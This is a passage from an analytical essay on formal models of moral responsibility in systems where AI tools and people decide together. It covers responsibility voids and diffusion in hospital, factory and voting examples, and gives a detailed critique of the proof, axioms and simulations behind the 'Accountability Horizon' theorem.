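| AI objects, physician treats anyway | Cannot happen | Physician |
| AI approves, physician refuses | Physician | Physician |
| AI approves, physician treats | AI and physician | Physician |

The first procedure has a void when the AI system blocks a treatment and diffusion of responsibility when the treatment goes ahead. In the second, exactly one participant is responsible for each outcome. But the rule depends only on which options the physician had, and a physician with one minute per case has the same options as one with an hour. The second procedure can therefore make the physician a moral crumple zone even though it has no voids.

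The hospital could also remove the void by letting the AI system decide alone. The system would then be the dictator and, under the rule, responsible for everything. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes a company whose single AI agent decides where six factories dump their waste. The paper counts this procedure as free of voids because the agent could always have avoided the harm. If AI systems cannot be morally responsible, the void has closed only in the formal sense, and the kind of gap that Matthias described remains.

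Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for the actions of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The mathematics can represent this by allowing only people and institutions to be responsible. Naumov and Tao's proof still works with that restriction, and it implies that a procedure has no voids only if, on every path, some person or institution can at some step secure either outcome.

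### More than two outcomes

Naumov and Tao give an example showing that the theorem fails when there are three possible outcomes. In a medical case with the same structure, an AI system shortlists two of three options (an antibiotic, a clot drug, or waiting), and the physician picks one of the two. Whatever the patient receives, the AI system could have left it off the list and the physician could have picked the other option. Both are therefore responsible for every outcome, although neither could ever have guaranteed whichever of the three they chose.

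But a void can reappear if someone describes the outcome differently. Suppose the AI system offers the antibiotic and waiting, the physician picks the antibiotic, and the patient dies of a clot. The family complains that the patient did not get the clot drug. The AI system could not have guaranteed that the patient would get it, even by listing it, because the physician could have picked something else. The physician could not pick it because the AI system did not offer it. So neither is responsible for the failure to give the clot drug, although both are responsible for giving the antibiotic.

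Mohsen and Naumov find the same effect in an example with three factories and three lakes, where each factory can dump its waste into either of two lakes. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. Each of the two is responsible for the deaths in that lake, because it could have used its other lake. But if the factories choose without knowing what the others are doing, none is responsible for the fact that fish died somewhere, because none could have guaranteed that all three lakes would be safe.

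### When only harm needs an explanation

Naumov and Tao's theorem requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, including good ones. Jiang and Naumov require this only for harmful outcomes, which is easier to achieve. Suppose two factories stand on a river and the fish die only if both dump their waste. Each factory could have saved the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible if the fish die, and there is no responsibility void. There is also no dictator, because neither factory could have killed the fish alone.

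This weaker requirement suits a hospital that worries only about giving harmful treatments. If the AI system and the physician must both approve a treatment, both are responsible for any harm it does. The void affects only patients who went without a treatment they needed. A hospital can say that its procedure has no voids if it ignores these patients, but deaths from lack of treatment are common.

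### Power without knowledge

In 2017, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after they tied. Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to explain why having a winning option is not enough to make someone responsible. Alice hides a long straw and a short straw in her hand, and Bob draws one. If Bob loses, he could have won by drawing the other straw, so the rule as stated so far makes him responsible for losing. This is absurd because he could not tell the straws apart.

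They therefore require a participant to know a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Bob did not know one, and Alice did not have one because she could not control which straw Bob drew. Nobody is responsible, so drawing straws has a void.

With this change, procedures without voids lie strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship. A procedure has no voids if, on every path, somebody at some step knows how to secure each of the two outcomes. If a procedure has no voids, then on every path somebody at some step has the power to secure both outcomes and knows how to secure at least one. This weaker condition does not rule out voids. For example, if Bob can also withdraw instead of drawing, he knows how to lose, and he has the power to win but doesn't know how. If he draws the wrong straw, still nobody is responsible for his defeat.

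A physician who must choose between an antibiotic and a clot drug is in Bob's position if no test can distinguish the two illnesses. If a reliable scan is available, the physician does know a strategy, which is to order the scan and treat whichever illness it shows.

### Having only one person responsible

Hospitals may also want to avoid diffusion of responsibility, because people who share responsibility can blame each other or wait for someone else to act. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which participants act one at a time and know what the others have done. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, however many outcomes there are. With only two participants, one of them must be a dictator from the start. A hospital in which one AI system and one physician take turns must therefore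 accept diffusion or let one of them control the outcome completely.

With three participants, nobody needs that much power at the start. Suppose a clerk sends each patient to one of two physicians, who then decides alone. The clerk cannot guarantee any treatment, and neither physician can decide about a patient who goes to the other. Exactly one physician is still responsible for each decision.

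An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. In a simplified picture of US lawmaking, Congress can secure either outcome, because it can reject a bill or pass it and override the President's veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die, both are responsible, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

The theorem does not cover people who vote at the same time. A majority vote by three people on paper ballots has no dictator and no diffusion, but only because no voter is ever responsible for the result.

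Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. They want at least k participants to be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that each can make up for the others' mistakes. In a variation on their six-factory example, the factories dump their waste in order, and the fish in a lake die only if four factories use it. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can keep the fish alive by sending one load to each lake, because the other agent's factories can then add at most two more loads to any lake. Both are therefore responsible if fish die. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control makes at least k participants responsible for every harm, then some division among just k participants does too. Shared responsibility could make a system of AI agents safer, but adding a second responsible AI agent doesn't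 help if no person can answer for the harm.

### Changing the order

When people act in turn, those who act later know more and can sometimes prevent harm that nobody could have prevented if they had all acted at once. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles must present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose separately and no colours match, the competition disqualifies them and nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match.

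If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible because each could have matched her, so there is diffusion instead of a void. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, because neither man could be sure that she would match him. Taking turns cannot always help, as the clemency procedure shows. It also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because anyone who could guarantee safety when acting at the same time as the others can still do so when they take turns.

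### Checking a procedure for voids

A void is easy to find in a procedure with two participants, but much harder to find in a large one. Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is for a computer to check a procedure written as a compact logical formula. To rule out voids, the computer must show that for every way the harm can come about, there is a participant with an alternative action that prevents the harm for every possible reaction by those who act later. Computer scientists call this a Π3 problem because the condition has three alternating parts, "for every", "there is" and "for every". Ruling out diffusion is a Π2 problem, with two alternating parts. Surprisingly, ruling out both together is also only Π2.

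Both problems are among the hardest of their kind. No known method solves either one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problems are hard because the formula is compact. Shi shows that if an investigator has drawn every possible path as a tree, the time needed to check it grows only in proportion to the tree's size. But a tree for twenty participants who each make one yes-or-no decision has more than a million endings.

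*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) proposes a field of research on designing procedures that make individuals accountable. Procedures are hard to check, which is a good reason to design them for accountability from the start.

### Responsibility for the void

When the clemency board refuses an innocent prisoner's request, it could not have guaranteed a release. But by supporting the request and leaving the decision to the governor, it could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for a refusal. Shi uses the term "higher-order responsibility" for being responsible for the lack of a responsible person. The board is second-order responsible for the prisoner staying in jail, which comes closer to the ordinary view that the board is to blame.

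The idea extends to higher orders. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes three factories, A, B and C, which decide in that order whether to dump waste into a river. Each has enough waste to kill all the fish.

- If only C dumps, C could have saved the fish and is responsible in the ordinary sense.
- If A holds back but B dumps, nobody could have guaranteed the fish's survival. B is second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths.
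- If A dumps, nothing B or C does can make anyone responsible in the first two ways. A is third-order responsible, because A could have held back and left only the other two cases.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n participants each act once, in turn and with full information, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at order n or lower.

In the hospital where the AI system and the physician must both approve treatment, the AI system is second-order responsible if it blocks a needed treatment, because it could have left the decision to the physician. That does not help if AI systems cannot be responsible. But the analysis can also include the hospital, which chose the procedure before either acted. The hospital is second-order responsible too, because it could have let the physician decide freely, and someone would then have been responsible for the failure to treat. Shi makes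 the same point about managers who assign tasks and bodies that set rules.

The theorem guarantees that someone can be named as responsible, but not that this person did anything wrong. Responsibility here depends on what participants could have done, not on whether they had good reasons for what they did. The order of responsibility is also a poor measure of blame. Factory A's waste is enough to kill the fish, yet A is only third-order responsible if it dumps, while C is responsible in the ordinary sense if it does the same after the others held back.

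### Best efforts

When people must vote at the same time rather than in turn, often nobody is responsible for the result under the could-have-prevented rule. Mohsen and Naumov give the example of three people who vote unanimously, on paper ballots, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so under the rule nobody is responsible for its death, even though each could have voted to spare it.

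In their studies of committee decisions, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) and Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte (2022) use a definition that fits such cases better. A person is responsible if they did not take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. Under this definition, all three voters are responsible for the cat's death.

Both studies concern committees that judge a question by several criteria. Suppose three doctors vote on whether a patient's heart, lungs and kidneys are strong enough for an operation. Each thinks one organ is too weak, but a different one. Every organ therefore passes by two votes to one, and the committee approves the operation, though all three doctors think it unsafe. Each doctor could have done most to prevent the operation by voting against all three organs. Under the definition, taken literally, each doctor is therefore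 to blame for not voting dishonestly about the two organs they thought were strong enough.

According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved that such a procedure must be a dictatorship if it never leaves an outcome with no one responsible (a void) and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome (fragmentation). Duijf and Van De Putte worked out exactly when voids occur without referring to dictators, so dictatorship matters less under some definitions of responsibility than under others. But Mohsen and Naumov point out that best efforts are hard to define when people act several times or in turn, so defining responsibility by best efforts does not transfer easily to a chain of AI systems and reviewers.

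### Blaming the group

The main alternative is to hold a group responsible. One way is to blame the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by acting together. If factory A holds back its waste while B and C dump theirs, B and C could have guaranteed the fish's survival together but not alone. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other. Under higher-order responsibility, only B is responsible, which avoids this problem. There may also be several smallest groups. When the dancers choose separately, Ann and Bob could have agreed on a colour, but so could Ann and Charles.

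The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a different kind of group responsibility. They argue that an organised group, such as a company or a court, can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. The doctors' committee, for example, judges the operation safe although none of its members does. Pettit argues that if we never held such groups responsible, nobody would answer for some harms, and people could exploit this by organising themselves so that no individual was to blame.

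Holding the group responsible works for a hospital, which has money, makes decisions and can change its procedures. It works less well for a group of only an AI system and a physician who together could have treated the patient. They have no shared budget or management, and if the AI system cannot bear any responsibility, calling the group responsible may leave the physician with all of it.

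## The Accountability Horizon theorem and its proof

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga published a theorem about how completeness can fail when all the participants are too bad at predicting an outcome. A responsibility void has a different cause, since it arises when nobody could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three participants form a mixed cycle, and none of them could predict a certain outcome with a probability above 30%. The foreseeability bound then limits each to 30% of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 90%. If nobody else influenced the outcome, attributability rules out giving the remaining 10% to an outsider.

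Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that autonomous AI systems make outcomes this hard to predict for everyone in the loop. The Accountability Horizon is the level of autonomy above which the shares cannot add up to one. If the smallest mixed cycle has c participants, the horizon is 1 − 1/c, or about 0.667 for a cycle of three.

### The model

The model starts with humans, AI systems and an interaction graph. Tibebu and Shemtaga add a structural causal model, with one equation for each participant and one for the outcome. A participant's equation gives its action as a function of chance and of what it receives along the graph's arrows. In the hospital, one equation gives the recommender's proposal for every ranking the diagnostic model might send it. To work out what would have happened if the physician had acted differently, an investigator can fix the physician's action and solve the remaining equations.

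In a loop like the hospital's, the equations depend on one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that any disturbance shrinks as it travels round the loop, so that the actions settle into a single stable combination. If each of three participants passes on half of any change it receives, a change of 1 shrinks to 0.125 after one trip round the loop and to about 0.016 after two. The theorem does not cover loops that amplify changes indefinitely.

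The returning changes in this example add up to 0.125/(1 − 0.125), or about 0.14. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this sum the interaction residual. They use it to argue that the separate effects of participants in a loop do not add up to their total effect, but the theorem's proof does not depend on the residual.

They also assume that each AI system mixes two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

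AI system's policy = (1 − x) × human-aligned policy + x × autonomous policy

The human-aligned policy reflects what the supervisor wants, and the autonomous policy draws on information that only the AI system has. If x is 0.3, the system behaves as though it followed the autonomous policy 30% of the time. For an agent built on a language model, Tibebu and Shemtaga identify the human-aligned policy with following instructions and the autonomous policy with choosing tools and reasoning independently. They concede that the split is less natural for a network trained end to end, where human intentions are only implicit in the training data.

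### Measuring autonomy

The weight x is the system's executive autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga also define as the probability that it acts in a way its supervisor would not approve:

x = P(action outside the set the supervisor would approve)

A hospital could estimate this from how often its physicians reject the system's proposals.

Epistemic autonomy, e, measures how far the system's beliefs differ from what its supervisor's beliefs would reveal about them. If B is the AI system's beliefs and S the supervisor's, then

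e = 1 − I(B; S) / H(B)

H(B) is the entropy of the system's beliefs, the same measure of uncertainty that Douer and Meyer use. I(B; S) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the diagnostic model's beliefs have 2 bits of entropy and knowing the physician's beliefs removes 0.3 bits. Then e is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85.

Compound autonomy is x × e, which for the diagnostic model is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. Tibebu and Shemtaga interpret this as the fraction of the model's behaviour that comes from the autonomous policy and rests on beliefs the supervisor cannot see. They multiply x and e because they regard them as independent dimensions of autonomy.

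The paper also defines evaluative autonomy, which is how independently a system judges outcomes, and social autonomy, which is how independently it communicates with others. Both enter a weighted average that summarises how autonomous the whole collective is, but neither affects the threshold.

### The four axioms

Tibebu and Shemtaga call a division of responsibility legitimate if it satisfies four axioms for every type of outcome. In the table, r is a participant's share of responsibility, CE is its causal effect on the outcome, and f is its foresight, the probability it could assign to the outcome given its own action and information.

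| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants who causally affect the outcome have a share. | r > 0 only if CE > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | No participant's share exceeds its foresight. | r ≤ f for every participant |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has a share of some fixed minimum size, τ. | r ≥ τ for some participant |
| Completeness | The shares add up to one. | sum of all r = 1 |

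For attributability, Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Aristotle, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, and Wright's NESS test. Their own measure of causal effect, which is simpler than the NESS test, is the difference between the probability of the outcome given what the participant did and its probability given some baseline action, such as ordering a scan. This is a probabilistic but-for test, so it can miss causes that are each sufficient on its own.

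They justify the foreseeability bound by appealing to the Kantian principle that "ought implies can", Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, and proportional liability in tort law. The legal support is weak. Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, considers a rule that makes defendants pay damages in proportion to the probability that they are liable, and supports it only in certain cases with several defendants. When just one of many defendants could have caused the injury, Kaye thinks the most likely one should ordinarily pay all the damages, even if the probability that they are liable is below one half.

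Kaye's probability also differs from the axiom's because it measures a court's doubt, after the event, about whether the defendant is liable, while the axiom's measures the participant's own uncertainty, beforehand, about what will happen. A company that knowingly took a small risk and is certainly liable for the resulting injury would pay in full under the discount rule, but could have only a tiny share of the responsibility under the foreseeability bound.

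Non-vacuity excludes divisions in which everyone's share is negligible. If a hundred participants could each foresee an outcome with a probability of 1%, giving each 1% of the responsibility would satisfy the other three axioms, but no one would have much to answer for. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Bovens here, as well as Koppell's *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), which distinguishes five dimensions of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. None of the five is a minimum share, though liability and responsibility would mean little if everyone's share were tiny.

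Tibebu and Shemtaga give three grounds for completeness. The first is a principle they find in Roman law, that every harm for which someone can sue has a defendant. The second is Bovens's work, which they interpret as requiring that all responsibility be assigned, because unassigned responsibility looks the same as a failure to find the people responsible. The third is the NESS test, which they treat as dividing up all the causal responsibility, although the test only separates causes from non-causes and does not measure each cause's share.

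Bovens's work is awkward support for the theorem. One of the four strategies he lists is to hold the organisation itself to account, so that a court need not work out what each official did. He also describes a problem of many eyes, in which a public body must answer to a parliament, courts, auditors and professional associations, all with different standards. Their verdicts may conflict and need not add up to one.

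### Outcomes that only the loop can affect

The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of one mixed cycle can influence, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call cycle-emergent. They argue that every mixed cycle has at least one, namely the combination of actions on which the loop settles. In the hospital, this might be that the diagnostic model ranks pneumonia first, the recommender proposes an antibiotic and the physician accepts it. A pharmacist who then dispenses the drug has no effect on that combination and so, by attributability, has no share of the responsibility for it. (This assumes that nobody outside sends anything into the loop that would change where it settles.)

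The patient's death is probably not cycle-emergent. A nurse who recognised the signs of a clot might have prevented it, so the nurse could share responsibility for it. The theorem therefore applies directly to responsibility for the loop's decision, and it extends to the resulting harm only if nobody else could have affected it.

### A limit on everyone's foresight

The next step connects autonomy to prediction. Suppose the physician wants to predict what the diagnostic model will do. With a probability of 1 − x, or 0.70, its action comes from the human-aligned policy, and Tibebu and Shemtaga allow that the physician might predict this perfectly. With a probability of 0.30 it comes from the autonomous policy, and then they put the chance of a correct prediction at no more than 1 − e, or 0.15. The physician's accuracy is therefore at most

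(1 − x) + x(1 − e) = 1 − xe

which is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.745. The treatment recommender has an x of 0.25 and an e of 0.70, so the limit for predicting it is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.825.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing information cannot add to it. The physician can predict where the loop will settle only by predicting the AI systems' actions, so the physician can have no more information about the outcome than about those actions.

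A single limit that applies to everyone has to be based on the least autonomous AI system. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI system in a mixed cycle. In the hospital, this is the recommender's 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that everyone in the loop has to predict at least one AI system whose compound autonomy is Λ or higher, so nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ. They apply the limit to the AI systems as well, because the diagnostic model cannot predict how the others will respond to its ranking.

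This limit is the step most open to dispute. Once someone accepts it, the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

### From the limit to the theorem

Take the smallest mixed cycle, with c participants, and an outcome that only they can affect.

1. By attributability, everyone outside the cycle has a share of zero.
2. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share exceeds its foresight, which is at most 1 − Λ. The c members together can therefore have at most c(1 − Λ).
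3. By completeness, their shares must add up to 1, so c(1 − Λ) must be at least 1.
4. Rearranging gives Λ ≤ 1 − 1/c. If Λ is higher than that, no division of responsibility satisfies all three axioms.

The loop's capacity for responsibility is c(1 − Λ). When this is below 1, 1 − c(1 − Λ) is the fraction of responsibility that nobody can bear.

| Participants in the smallest mixed cycle | Accountability Horizon |
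|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 |

Larger loops have higher thresholds because more participants can each take a small share.

The proof does not need non-vacuity, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. If τ is small, completeness already implies it. For example, if five shares add up to one, at least one of them must be a fifth or more. Non-vacuity matters only if the minimum τ is large. Nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so nobody can have half of the responsibility once Λ is above 0.5. Setting τ to 0.5 therefore lowers the threshold for a loop of three from 0.667 to 0.5.

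In the proof, AI systems can have shares of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga also give a separate limit of n(1 − Λ) for the total share of n humans. If the loop contains one human and AI systems cannot be responsible for anything, that person's share is at most 1 − Λ, so some responsibility goes unassigned whenever Λ is above zero. Most philosophers think current AI systems cannot be responsible, and on that view the horizon for such a loop is zero.

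### A hospital, a trading firm and a government

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three systems, using autonomy figures that they chose for illustration. The hospital has five physicians and three AI systems.

| AI system | Executive autonomy | Epistemic autonomy | Compound autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| Treatment recommender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Resource allocator | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 |

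The calculation leaves out the allocator, which belongs to no mixed cycle. The smallest mixed cycle consists of the diagnostic model, the recommender and one physician. Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667, and the cycle's capacity is 3 × 0.825, or 2.475. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that the hospital can divide up all of the responsibility. If only the physician could be responsible, though, the hospital could assign at most 82.5% of it.

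The trading firm is much closer to the limit. It has ten traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. The agents' executive autonomy averages 0.92 and their epistemic autonomy averages 0.75. The graph contains 77 mixed cycles, the smallest with three participants. Λ is 0.621, so the capacity is 3 × (1 − 0.621) = 1.137.

Measurement error could easily account for a margin this narrow. Suppose the firm estimated the least autonomous agent's executive autonomy at 0.92 and its epistemic autonomy at 0.675, which gives the Λ of 0.621. If both estimates were 0.03 too low, the true Λ would be 0.95 × 0.705, or about 0.670, just above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend treating a system this close to the horizon as above it.

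They then make the trading agents more autonomous by closing a fraction θ of the gap between each agent's scores and 1. For example, an executive autonomy of 0.92 rises to 0.936 when θ is 0.2. The firm reaches the threshold when θ is about 0.13. At 0.2, they report a Λ of 0.700 and a capacity of 0.900, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassignable. If the loop contains one trader and two agents, the trader can have at most 30% and the agents 60%. Their formula actually gives a Λ of at most 0.697, which leaves about 9% unassignable, but the firm is above the threshold either way. At full autonomy, nobody can have any share.

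In the third example, twenty officials and staff use four AI systems to draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse the effects of regulations and answer letters from constituents. The AI systems do not react to the officials' review within the same decision, so the arrangement is feedforward and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI systems are. Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that responsibility can always be fully divided among the officials and AI systems, which requires a separate argument.

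### Below the horizon

The theorem shows only that full allocation is impossible above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that full allocation is always possible below the threshold, by giving each participant a share in proportion to its foresight. If three participants could foresee an outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8, their shares would be 44%, 33% and 22%. These shares add up to 100% apart from rounding, and each is below the participant's own limit.

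For this method to work, the probabilities must add up to at least one. If they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, scaling them up to a total of one would push every participant above its limit. A low Λ permits good foresight but does not guarantee it, so Tibebu and Shemtaga read into the NESS test a requirement that the contributors' foresight together account for all the responsibility. They also assume that participants have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they have some causal effect on it, which keeps the method from giving a share to someone who had no part in it.

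### What has to be given up

Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a trilemma from these results. A collective can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: autonomy above the horizon, shares limited by causal contribution and foresight, and full allocation with at least one substantial share.

An organisation that keeps both the autonomy and the limits on shares must leave some responsibility unassigned. To assign all of it while keeping the autonomy, the organisation can name a human overseer to take the rest, whether or not that person influenced the outcome or could foresee it. This is how an organisation might deliberately create a moral crumple zone. Alternatively, it can reduce the autonomy.

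Allowing a small part of the responsibility to go unassigned raises the horizon slightly. If the shares need only add up to γ, the horizon becomes 1 − γ/c. With three participants, requiring only 90% of the responsibility to be assigned, rather than all of it, raises the horizon from 0.667 to 0.700.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also say that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole contributed, an idea they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. That change alone would not be enough, because the foreseeability bound would still limit each individual. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals, and leave the mathematics to a later paper.

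### Audits and transparency

Another corollary is that transparency, explanations and audits cannot remove the impossibility while autonomy stays above the horizon. An audit board can change how an organisation assigns responsibility after an outcome, but it cannot raise the loop's capacity because it does not change what the participants could foresee beforehand.

In this model, transparency can help by reducing epistemic autonomy. Suppose the least autonomous trading agent has an executive autonomy of 0.92 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.76, which gives a Λ of about 0.70. The firm then introduces a display that shows its traders more about what the agents believe, and this agent's epistemic autonomy falls to 0.72. Λ falls to about 0.66 and the capacity rises to 1.01, so full allocation is possible again, provided that the traders and agents can predict as well as the limit allows.

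In the ordinary sense of the word, the agent is no less autonomous just because the traders understand it better, since it could be making exactly the same trades. The corollary seems to count against transparency mainly because Tibebu and Shemtaga include what the supervisor does not know in their measure of the AI system's autonomy.

### The simulations

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five humans and five AI systems. They drew the autonomy scores uniformly between 0 and 1 and used three densities of arrows, with 1,000 systems at each. Every system with Λ below its threshold had a shortfall of zero, and every system with a mixed cycle and Λ above its threshold had a positive shortfall. They say this confirms that the model is internally consistent but does not show that it describes real systems.

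The test could hardly have turned out differently, because Λ > 1 − 1/c is a rearrangement of the condition that the shortfall, 1 − c(1 − Λ), is positive. In a second test, random changes to the weights on the four kinds of autonomy never moved a system across the threshold. That result was just as predictable, because the weights do not appear in the formula.

Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. When both scores are uniformly distributed, an AI system's compound autonomy exceeds 0.5, the lowest possible threshold, only about 15% of the time. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI systems in mixed cycles, and in graphs this dense, those cycles usually include all five AI systems. The chance that all five exceed 0.5 is less than one in ten thousand. At most a handful of the 3,000 systems should therefore have been above the threshold, but Tibebu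 and Shemtaga report average shortfalls for systems above it of 0.11, 0.19 and 0.28 at the three densities. They may have calculated Λ from fewer AI systems than their definition requires.

A further experiment, with three humans and two highly autonomous AI systems, has the opposite problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga report that the proportion above the threshold rose from 6.9% to 27.2% as they raised the minimum share, τ, from 0.01 to 0.5. With the scores and graphs they describe, it should already have been over half at τ = 0.01.

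## Which steps of the theorem hold

The last step of Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof, which adds up the participants' limits, is correct. But it relies on a limit on foresight that is wrong for many outcomes, and responsibility cannot always be fully allocated below the horizon. Hardly anyone has published a response to the theorem, so the objections below are new unless attributed to someone.

### Adding up the limits

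If each contributor's share of responsibility has a cap and the caps add up to less than one, the shares cannot add up to one. If the caps add up to at least one, dividing responsibility in proportion to them keeps every share within its cap. Full allocation under attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness is therefore possible exactly when the contributors' foresight adds up to at least one. This holds for any group, with or without AI systems or loops.

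Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar shortfall with a different cap. One of their methods, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as it can without giving any member or group more than the harm they could have prevented by changing their own behaviour. In the earlier example of ten patients with clots, the physician ignores the flawed recommender, and changing only one of them would not have saved anyone. Each one's cap is therefore zero, so the method assigns no blame for the four avoidable deaths.

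The Shapley value has no limit based on foresight. It allocates all of the blame and gives none to non-contributors, so attributability is compatible with full allocation. The shortfall in the theorem comes from adding the foresight limit.

### Information is not probability

The proof limits how much information each participant has about where the loop will settle, and then treats this as a limit on the probability they can give to the outcome. Suppose a trader and two trading agents form a loop that ends in a sale on 90% of days, and none of them has any information about which days will be exceptions. Each can still give a sale today a probability of 0.9. If Λ, the lowest compound autonomy in the loop, is 0.7, the theorem limits each participant's foresight to 0.3 and their total to 0.9. Their actual foresight adds up to 2.7, so they can divide all of the responsibility.

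The error is clearest at full autonomy, when Λ is 1. The theorem then implies that nobody has any foresight, yet anyone can give heads a probability of 0.5 before a coin toss.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix contains a better formula:

foresight ≤ probability of the outcome + √(information / 2)

The first term is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome happens anyway. The theorem's final limit of 1 − Λ leaves it out. The table adds it back and shows the resulting limits on average foresight for a loop of three participants with Λ at 0.7. Under the proof, each participant then has at most 30% of the information needed to predict whether the outcome will occur. The theorem's own limits are 0.30 and 0.90 in every row.

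| How often the outcome occurs | Limit for each participant | Limit for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 |

The impossibility survives for outcomes that occur 10% of the time or less, but not for common ones.

It also holds when the loop has many equally likely outcomes. Suppose there are 16, and nobody has more than 10% of the information needed to tell which will occur. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that nobody can name the right outcome more than a third of the time, so three participants cannot always divide the responsibility in full. But a client who lost their savings cares about the loss, not which of the 16 combinations of trades caused it. If eight of the combinations would have lost the money, the base rate for the loss is 50%, and the limits are much looser.

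### Predicting the other members

The proof uses epistemic autonomy to limit how well anyone can predict an AI system, but epistemic autonomy only compares the system's beliefs with its supervisor's. Suppose the two trading agents are copies of one model. The trader cannot see what they believe, but each copy may predict the other almost perfectly. If the trader's foresight is 0.3 and each agent's is 0.95, the three values add up to 2.2.

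The proof assumes that every member has to predict some AI system, but in a loop of one human and one AI system, the AI system has to predict only the human. This is because each participant's foresight is calculated with that participant's own action already given. Suppose Λ is 0.6 and the human almost always accepts what the system proposes. The human's foresight is at most 0.4, while the system's could be close to 1. Their combined foresight could therefore be almost 1.4, but according to the theorem it can be at most 0.8, which would make full allocation impossible.

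Under both objections, responsibility can be fully allocated only by assigning most of it to AI systems, which will not reassure anyone who thinks such systems cannot be responsible.

### Rare harms

Suppose a driver takes a blind bend too fast, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. Under the foreseeability bound, the driver can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. If nobody else contributed, no one bears the other 99%. Completeness therefore fails in a case with no AI system and no loop, although Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that feedforward systems always permit full allocation.

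The bound also conflicts with our intuitions about deliberate harm. It implies that a sniper who takes a shot with a 5% chance of success, and kills the victim, could bear at most 5% of the responsibility for the death.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument for full allocation, both in feedforward systems and below the horizon, requires the contributors' foresight to add up to at least one. They read this requirement into the NESS test, but that test does not depend on how well anyone could predict the result. The requirement is also not met in the driver's case.

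It can also be false when autonomy is low. Suppose a tax office's AI system exactly follows its supervisor's policy of auditing one return in a hundred, chosen at random. The system's executive autonomy is zero, so its compound autonomy is zero too. But neither the system nor the supervisor could have given a particular taxpayer's audit a probability above 1%, so together they can bear at most 2% of the responsibility for it. The paper's simulations could not have revealed cases like this, because they never calculated anyone's actual foresight.

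Full allocation can thus be impossible below the horizon, as with the audit, and possible above it, as with the sale that happens on 90% of days, so the horizon is not the sharp boundary that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe. They also argue that somebody below the horizon always has a substantial share, but here they assume that some participant has foresight of at least 1 − Λ, when they derived in the proof that every participant has foresight of at most 1 − Λ.

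Attributability can also make it impossible to assign responsibility in feedforward systems. If both fraud-detection models at the welfare office were certain to flag a claimant, neither had any causal effect by Tibebu and Shemtaga's but-for measure, so neither can have a share of the responsibility.

The absence of a loop also doesn't guarantee that separate effects add up to the total, contrary to what Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest. In the earlier calculation for a single pass through the hospital, each error alone added nothing to the patient's risk, but all three together added 60 percentage points. The Shapley value still divided all 60 points among the participants.

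### Extra members and passive machines

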